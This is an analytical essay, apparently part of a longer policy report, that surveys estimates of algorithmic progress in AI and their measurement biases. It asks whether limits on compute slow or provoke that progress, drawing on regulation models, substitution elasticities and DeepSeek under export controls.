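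Critics of early restriction can reply that it also has drawbacks, some of them permanent. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and giving them access through large cloud providers instead. The providers would gain customers and so have a reason to defend the rule after it was no longer needed. A limit on research could break up a team that no later government could reassemble. Economists who study investment have long held that an irreversible commitment needs a stronger justification than a reversible one, because waiting keeps the choice open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this to firms deciding whether to adopt AI, and finds that uncertainty can favour waiting or running a small trial to learn more before committing. By the same reasoning, a government unsure about algorithmic progress could favour a trial of chip tracking over a permanent cap.

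*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both kinds of loss into one model. Society learns about a technology's dangers partly by scaling it up, which it cannot undo, and partly by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. A firm that does not bear all the harm will tend to scale up too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, so it does not rely on a promise that future governments might break.

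This is a good reply to the objection that early limits are hard to undo, because the rule is designed to loosen when the news is good. But the result assumes that the regulator can observe how far the technology has been scaled. Better algorithms weaken a cap on physical FLOP, so the speed limit would have to apply to effective compute or to tested capabilities, and measuring effective compute requires an estimate of the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress.

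*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), gives a rough estimate of how productive safety research must be for a regulator to keep two promises at once. The regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At his central value for research productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all of the company's compute. The schedule allows 30 months, so the regulator cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 57 percent of the central value.

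One policy that keeps both promises at a productivity somewhat above that minimum cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would get from AI services over five years, and they get nothing in the first two. If the regulator could rely on the central value, the smallest loss under a policy of this kind would be 4.1 percent. Gan took the risk figures from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they show the size of the trade-off only if those judgments are about right. The gap between 13 and 4.1 percent still shows the value of better evidence, because a regulator who could rule out the pessimistic cases would get the same protection with a much smaller loss to customers.

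### Who chooses the range

Gan's regulator has to guarantee the result at every productivity it cannot rule out, so the lowest of those values determines the policy. Similarly, if a rule is designed for the worst case in a range of algorithmic progress, the fastest rate in the range determines the rule. A regulator who plans for progress of 50× a year has 14 months to respond, and one who plans for 200× has about ten. Experiments don't establish the upper limit of the range, so somebody has to choose it.

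Assigning probabilities to the rates reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Ho's survey of estimates also lists a 2025 guess by the researcher Aaron Scher, which centres on 20× a year with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. A lognormal distribution fitted to Scher's figures gives a 19 percent chance that the outsider arrives within one year, against 3 percent with Ho's. For arrival within five years, the two nearly agree, at 88 and 86 percent. The choice between these two informed guesses therefore matters much more to a regulator deciding whether to declare an emergency this year than to one with a five-year plan. Ho warned that his own numbers might change from day to day.

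Modellers can at least use data to limit the choice. Robalino and Lempert had more than 40 parameters to set. They rejected the usual method of giving each one a probability distribution, because nobody had good enough information and different groups had very different expectations. Instead, they gave most of the parameters a plausible range and used a search program to look for combinations that passed three tests. The model had to reproduce 1995 energy market shares, match current emissions and energy use, and show no new technology growing from 1 to 50 percent of the market in under 20 years. The last test allowed somewhat faster change than had happened in the past. The search found 1,611 combinations, and their yearly carbon emissions over the century still ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tonnes.

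An AI modeller could test rates of progress against the record in the same way, discarding any that would have predicted models much better or worse than those developers actually built. This would remove some extreme values but could not establish a natural upper limit. RAND could test every possible value because compensation after a terrorist attack must be between 0 and 100 percent of losses. No one has measured such a ceiling for algorithmic progress, and if AI systems take over more of the research, progress over the next few years may fall outside anything in the record.

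People can also use a very wide range to justify any policy. A company that opposes regulation can call for patience by citing the low end, where the outsider takes more than six years, while a campaigner for a ban can cite the high end of the same published analysis, where no defence is ready in time. The break-even figures are harder to misuse because they do not depend on anyone's range. A three-year defence fails if progress exceeds 4.6× a year, so an opponent of faster action has to argue that progress will stay below that rate, and others can check that argument against the measurements.

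## How fast algorithms have improved, and how well this is measured

An official who argues that progress will stay below 4.6× a year needs evidence about the past rate, which nobody observes directly. Researchers can look up a model's release date and test scores, and they can sometimes estimate its training compute, although many developers keep that figure secret. They then count the improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists calculate total factor productivity in the same way, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any mistake about compute or capability therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

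### Reading the rate off published models

In the simpler method, the analyst picks one capability level and tracks the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it. If the first model to score 50 percent on some test used 10^24 FLOP, and another model matched it a year later with 2 × 10^23, the requirement fell fivefold in a year. With several such points, the analyst draws a line on a logarithmic scale and takes the rate from its slope.

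Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the performance level the analyst picks. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted trend lines to the compute that image classifiers needed to reach a given accuracy. At 60 percent accuracy, the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months, which is about 3× a year. At 84 percent it halved every 5.4 months, and at 88 percent every three weeks, or about 250,000× a year. Few models reach the highest levels, and they come out close together, so one efficient new model can change the slope of the line.

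The same problem arises with language models. According to Anson Ho's survey of the evidence for Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a rate of progress of about 240 million× a year. Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis, which the survey also covers, found a rate of 30,000× a year at one capability level. Scher's median across levels, which such outliers hardly affect, was 16× a year.

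The other method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper measures capability by how well a model predicts the text in two standard collections, and assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of roughly 3× a year. When Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with updated data, the central estimate stayed at 3×, but the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64×.

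The range of 2× to 6× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is based on a single 2024 study and is close to what Ho and colleagues' original interval implies. Barnett's wider range also draws on Scher and on Ho's survey.

Ho and another group of colleagues tried a different statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that

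capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the estimate is 6× a year.

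That average rests on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. The first two generations imply 5× and 4× a year, and the third, LLaMA 3.1, implies 20×. Ho and colleagues did not know why, but *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* suggests a possible reason. Meta trained every size of LLaMA 3.1 on the same body of text, so the larger models may have gained less from their extra compute than they would have with more text. The estimate would then understate the effect of compute and overstate algorithmic progress.

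*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3× a year. Within two families of models that share the same algorithms, using ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If that relationship holds, a 3.3× increase takes nearly 14 times the effective compute. If physical training compute grew about fourfold a year, algorithmic progress has to account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

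| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (updated) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The same, plain regression | Statistical model | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| The same, direct observation | Line at each capability level | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, median | Line at each capability level | 16× | 2× to 200× around his own guess of 20× |
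| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Ho's overall guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho doubts that so many methods would find fast progress by coincidence. But the estimates are not fully independent. Ho led two of the studies, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker took their training compute figures from Epoch AI, where Ho works. Most of the data also end in 2025 or earlier.

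A later study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), suggests slower progress in language models. It estimates that the algorithmic gains all developers shared raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Compute usually grows four- to fivefold a year, so that increase would take five or six years, which implies a shared gain of only about 1.4× a year. Individual developers' own methods also made a large difference.

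### Why the error can run either way

Both methods compare models that developers chose to build, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how those choices can distort the estimate. The 2024 statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found differences of up to 61× in the compute that developers needed for the same capability. Developers can also learn from small experiments how good their algorithms are before deciding how much compute to spend on the full run, so the size of the run probably depends on the quality of the algorithms, which the analyst can't see.

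If the best developers also train the biggest models, because the same engineering skill helps with both, an analyst will attribute all of the big models' strong performance to their size. That leaves too little to attribute to better algorithms over time, so the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low.

The estimate can just as easily be too high. A developer with excellent algorithms may already lead the market with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one, while rivals with weaker methods spend heavily to keep up. Large models then look weak for their size, so the analyst concludes that compute matters little and attributes most of the improvement to time.

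Whitfill simulated progress of 45 percent a year, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between the hidden quality of a developer's methods and the amount of training data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers are assumed to differ, so the simulation is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

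One comparison suggests that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. The rate is calculated by dividing the yearly improvement by the benefit of extra data. Ho and colleagues' fit put that benefit at about 0.04, while experiments that vary the data and keep the algorithms fixed, and so have no selection bias, put it at about 0.37. If the second number is right and nothing else changes, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high, and 3× a year becomes growth of about 13 percent a year. Ho, in the survey, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill offers the ninefold figure only as a first pass, since the studies differ in other ways, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

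Whitfill's proposed solution is for researchers to run experiments in which they set the compute or the algorithm themselves.

### Tests that developers train for, and training that nobody reports

Estimates based on benchmarks can also overstate progress, because developers know which tests their customers watch and can train on similar material. This raises a model's score by more than its usefulness elsewhere. Ho thinks the estimates should be lowered for this reason, but only slightly, since skills learned for a test carry over to some extent. The problem may be worse for a regulator, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably gives extra weight to mathematics and reasoning, where compute requirements may have fallen faster than they have for a dangerous capability that no developer is training for.

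Missing data on post-training push the estimates the other way. Post-training is the work developers do on a model after the main run on large amounts of text, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. Ho and colleagues left it out in 2024. The later studies capture some of the gains from post-training, but public figures on the compute used for it are too sparse to show a trend.

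The gains from post-training are probably large. Ho's survey cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. These models use much more compute for each answer, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. The survey also lists gains of 5× to 30× for typical individual post-training methods. These are one-time gains, and an analyst can't convert them into a yearly rate without knowing how often such methods appear. The survey's only yearly figure is an informal 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

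### How much of the gain comes from data

Ho finds even his own estimate of 10× a year hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

Better data may account for much of the difference. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model, has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Its developers trained it on more text, much of it closer to the tasks used to test models. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data for developers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge was writing from experience and gave no detailed measurements, but proposed an experiment that would train an old and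 a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

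Changing both at once gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the whole period, much less than the 44× from multiplying the two gains (12× and 3.7×). The gains evidently overlap in compute, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because the improvements in test scores roughly add up. Multiplying separately measured improvements will overstate the total.

The experiment's results may not apply to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so carefully filtering their training text helps them a lot, while large models can tolerate lower average quality and benefit from the extra text. Patel and Han also think that many improvements in model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, which a small run can't show. Their data exclude material that developers buy from experts or generate with other models, and they did not study post-training.

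Data generated by larger models can greatly reduce the compute needed to train smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train the original, according to Ho's survey. Distillation may also explain the falling cost of using AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed score by about 3× a year. It treats the match with the 3× in pretraining as agreement between two measurements. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a widely discussed online critique, argues that the match is a coincidence and that small models get cheaper to use at a given quality mainly because developers distill them from ever better large ones.

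But better data can't explain much of the original 3× estimate, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed text, and Byrnes points out that better training data improve this only slightly.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025 and since revised, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce that total from the gains of individual inventions. They took a small Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with alternatives, including older ones. Most changes made less than a 2× difference. Together, the improvements they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×. Even with generous allowances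 for improvements they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100×.

They then trained both designs at many sizes and measured how fast prediction error fell as compute rose. Part of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest followed a power law:

avoidable error = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the Transformer's avoidable error but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The paper's first version estimated that advantage as 6.3× at a small scale and 26× at a larger one, and the revised version raised these estimates to 7.9× and 29×. A Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, which suggests that those improvements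 help about equally at every scale.

For the other scale-dependent change, the Chinchilla rebalancing, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas.

Extending the first version's curves to 10^23 FLOP gave a total gain of more than 20,000×, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000×, which the paper was trying to explain. The revised paper stops at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level, and finds a gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The move to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Better data or untested inventions might explain the remaining 6.5× gap.

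The main weakness is that the conclusion depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the first version extended its curves by five orders of magnitude or more. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers.

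The direction of the result is better supported than the total. The power laws fit the measurements closely, and two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all the sensitivity tests. At 2017 compute levels, the Transformer's estimated advantage is 77×, close to the 60× that Ho and colleagues attributed to it.

A single rate of progress is hard to interpret because measured efficiency gains can depend on how much compute is used. If a developer used the same modern Transformer recipe every year and only increased the compute, the recipe's efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a simpler Transformer.

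Byrnes concludes that Epoch AI's 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer, better core learning algorithms have probably contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He says he has never trained a language model. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT experiments leave out, including an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that gives about 2× by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that the study deliberately stops in early 2023. Another commenter argued that Ho and colleagues' data include models of many sizes after 2018, so the statistical method should be able to separate scale from time. In principle it can, but compute and time rise together so closely in those data that the separation is poor.

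*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, shows how much the estimated gain in efficiency depends on the compute assumed. Using the first version of the MIT results, it estimates a total gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, a doubling about every 7 months. If compute is held at 10^18 FLOP throughout, the gain is 155×, a doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155× comes from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and without it the doubling time would be far longer.

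Forethought also thinks the paper may understate scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a constant 2× gain to mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Other researchers have estimated gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. They disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it rises with compute.

These results undermine the formula E = A × C, in which algorithmic efficiency multiplies physical compute whatever its size. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative:

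capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute. While T is larger than A, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches T, further improvements have no effect until T increases. If T is 100, for example, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing. The real relationship is probably less extreme. If T has always grown, the two formulas can produce similar histories, but their predictions differ greatly if T stops growing.

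### Choosing a rate for a model

Some evidence comes from comparing models trained with similar or fixed compute, so that larger training runs can't explain the gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year.

| Comparison | Compute | Yearly gain | What it leaves out |
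|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6× | Post-training, private data |
| Forethought, 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | Better data, post-training |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, from Epoch AI | About the same for both | 2× to 5× | Tasks other than one test |

Zero algorithmic progress is therefore a poor forecast even if compute stops growing. The figures are lower than most estimates from published models, but the first two come from very small runs and leave out kinds of progress that have become important since 2024. There are too few figures to establish a rate of progress for runs of 10^25 FLOP.

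If developers keep building larger training runs, an analyst forecasting the next year or two can reasonably use Ho's estimate of 10×, with its range of 2× to 50×. The forecast should include scale-dependent gains, since developers will be training at the scale that produces them. The analyst should also say whether the rate covers post-training. Adding a separate allowance for reasoning models to a pretraining figure such as 3× is sensible, but adding it to the 10× counts the same gains twice.

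For a policy that stops compute from growing, 10× is probably too high. The available comparisons suggest a figure nearer 2×, though it could be much higher or lower. That figure doesn't account for any effect of the policy on research itself.

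## Whether limits on compute slow algorithmic progress or provoke it

A limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress or speed it up. The theory of induced innovation predicts that developers who are short of chips will work harder on methods that need fewer of them, much as companies patent more energy-saving inventions when energy prices rise. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that American restrictions on chip exports to China "forced efficiency innovations" there.

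Limits on compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea helps, and a developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, while the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million. All three spent most of that money on something other than the final training runs of released models. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

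Limits on compute can both slow and provoke algorithmic progress, since they may reduce the number of ideas researchers can test and change which ones they pursue. A modeller needs to know the net effect on the rate of progress, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute holds back frontier research.

The answer also depends on what the law limits. A cap on the size of a single training run does not restrict small experiments, and developers might even shift the compute they would have used for a bigger model to research. Export controls and limits on chip ownership reduce the compute available for both experiments and large training runs.

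### How well researchers can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For AI research, it is the percentage by which developers raise compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a developer who loses chips can make up much of the loss with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the compute to run their experiments.

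In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and developers gave each employee far more of it. Taken at face value, those changes imply an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

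But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which have grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't permit negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and near-frontier experiments perfect complements.

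The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and a different calculation of compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which would indicate complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate has even weaker support because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

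The standard formula for combining two inputs shows what these numbers would mean for a compute limit:

research effort = [w × K^r + (1 − w) × L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour, σ is the elasticity and w is the weight of compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put w at about two-thirds, based on a guess at how leading developers divide their research spending between chips and people. Suppose a government cuts a developer's research compute to a tenth:

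| Elasticity | Source of the value | Research effort left with the same staff | Staff needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, main estimate | 32% | 4.5 times as many |
| 1 | The dividing line | 22% | 100 times as many |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, other compute prices | 20% | About 6,000 times as many |
| 0.7 | An estimate for US manufacturing | 17% | No number is enough |
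| 0 | Perfect complements | 10% | No number is enough |

If its staff stays the same, the developer loses most of its research effort at either elasticity. The elasticity matters much more if the developer can add researchers. At 2.58, a modest increase in researchers makes up for the compute limit, while at 0.7 no number of researchers can. AI systems that do research may soon let developers add a great many researchers.

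The bottom row needs care because the second estimate concerns the number of near-frontier experiments. That number is research compute divided by the compute of the largest training runs. An export control reduces it for a Chinese developer trying to catch up with models trained elsewhere. A worldwide cap that shrank the largest runs and research budgets in the same proportion would not change it. On this view, such a cap might hardly slow the search for algorithms suited to the smaller runs it allows.

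Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is a milder constraint than estimates from other industries suggest, and that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. One reason is that halving the compute a model needs also lets researchers run twice as many experiments. Another is that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute.

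Josephson (2025) replies in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that what leading developers now call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Such experiments are large enough to show which ideas will work at scale, but a developer under a strict compute limit could not run many of them.

*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The experimenters had Anthropic's Opus 5.0 act as a researcher and made one version keep thinking while it waited for experiments to finish. The extra thinking made its results 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised total cost by 53 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. This is weak evidence that thinking can replace some experiments.

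### A model in which progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the work of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, takes the experiment bottleneck as its starting point. The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. F is a function that turns effective compute into METR's time horizon. The second equation is Jones's research equation with experiment compute in place of researchers, so for a given A, only more experiment compute can speed up discovery. A positive β means that ideas become harder to find over time.

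If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If training compute grows equally fast, then

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where s measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so each 1 percent of growth in compute adds about 0.9 percent to the time horizon. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

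One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. In that forecast, AI systems reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the standard is success on 80 percent of tasks, the delay is seven years. The dates are based on the pace of progress from 2019 to 2025, so the length of the delay is more useful than the dates.

The result follows from the assumption that only compute drives discovery. To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues used the two model families behind their estimate of algorithmic progress, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation in both. This supports the first equation but can't test the second, because the algorithms within each family never changed.

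In an appendix, they add researchers to the second equation and find that halving compute growth would cut growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. They mistakenly gave researchers a weight of 0.67, which Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute, but correcting this moves the answer closer to 50 percent, so the mistake hardly matters. A bigger problem, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, is that λ/β, like the measured trend, comes from years when compute grew fast, so some of the gains attributed to software research may have been made possible by rising compute.

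The equations also give an idea of what a complete freeze on experiment compute would do. Suppose β is 1 and algorithms are improving 3.5× a year when the freeze begins. Under the second equation, efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount every year. It improves about 2.3× in the first year and 1.2× in the fifth, for a five-year total of about 7×, compared with 525× if the 3.5× rate had continued. The estimate of about 2× a year from comparisons at fixed training compute does not include this slowdown, because developers' research budgets kept growing during the years it covers.

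Nothing in these equations lets scarcity direct research towards saving compute. If induced innovation is strong, the model overstates the delay.

### What it cost to find past innovations

Past discoveries offer some evidence on whether compute limits slow algorithmic progress, because we can estimate how much compute they needed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would limiting each developer to eight H100 chips.

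The cap on operations and the cap on chips block different innovations. The Transformer paper passes both, since it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, needed almost no FLOP because running it for a few steps was enough to show that it worked. But those steps needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, which exceeds the chip cap. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations.

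Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. If every innovation had contributed equally, losing half of them would halve the logarithmic rate of progress, a substantial slowdown from 10× a year to 3.2× even though research continued.

But counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change to a training formula. In the MIT experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress, the Transformer accounted for most of the measured gain. Because it took so little compute to invent, weighting innovations by effect could make the cap look even weaker. However, researchers learned how valuable the Transformer was from much larger runs in later years, and Barnett counts only the first paper.

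He also lists reasons why his numbers may be too high or too low. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the discoveries took more compute than the papers report. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have stopped unpromising runs earlier, so they could have made the same discoveries with less. They might also have turned to different problems, as induced innovation predicts, but data from years when compute was plentiful can't show whether they would have.

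A fixed cap on compute would become more restrictive over time. Among algorithmic innovations whose compute use can be measured, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year, or 100-fold in five years. Barnett estimates that the typical innovation will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and that a cap at that level might slow progress.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classify innovations by how their benefit changes with scale, rather than by what it took to find them. A compute-independent advance helps by about the same factor at every scale, while the benefit of a compute-dependent advance varies with scale. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, looked unimportant in 2019 tests on small models but became valuable once models outgrew their chips' memory.

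They trained small language models at two sizes, with and without various methods. Three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. For gains at full scale, they relied on published results, which imply 20× to 50× for the Transformer and about 7× for mixture of experts.

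Josephson, a member of the team, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of past gains. On the logarithmic scale used for growth rates, their share is about 85 percent. The published gains for the Transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention, which uses less compute on long texts, multiply to between about 700× and 2,500×. The compute-independent gain of 3.5× makes up the other 15 percent. This calculation is rough, because gains measured separately usually overlap.

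Josephson also says that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. Barnett's figure for the Transformer contradicts the claim about development but not the one about validation. A cap on training runs would probably leave people able to invent such methods, but remove much of the benefit and make it harder to notice which ones deserve attention.

### Chinese developers under export controls

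The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with the rules. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.8 million on full H100s. DeepSeek's methods included mixture of experts, low-precision arithmetic and multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model keeps in memory while processing text.

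The elevenfold difference in chip-hours between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 is poor evidence that controls forced the innovations. Ordinary progress doesn't seem to explain all of it, since Llama 3.1 came out only five months earlier, and progress of 10× a year would account for about 2.6× over that time. But this is only one pair of models, and other researchers have found gaps of up to 61× between developers at the same capability. Meta had also not used mixture of experts, and the chip-hours cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it.

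Much of what DeepSeek used already existed. Of the 17 innovations Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five, and he thinks developers tend to over-report their own work. Researchers were building mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, five years before the controls. Latent attention is a better candidate for an innovation that scarce compute led to, since DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, after the controls began.

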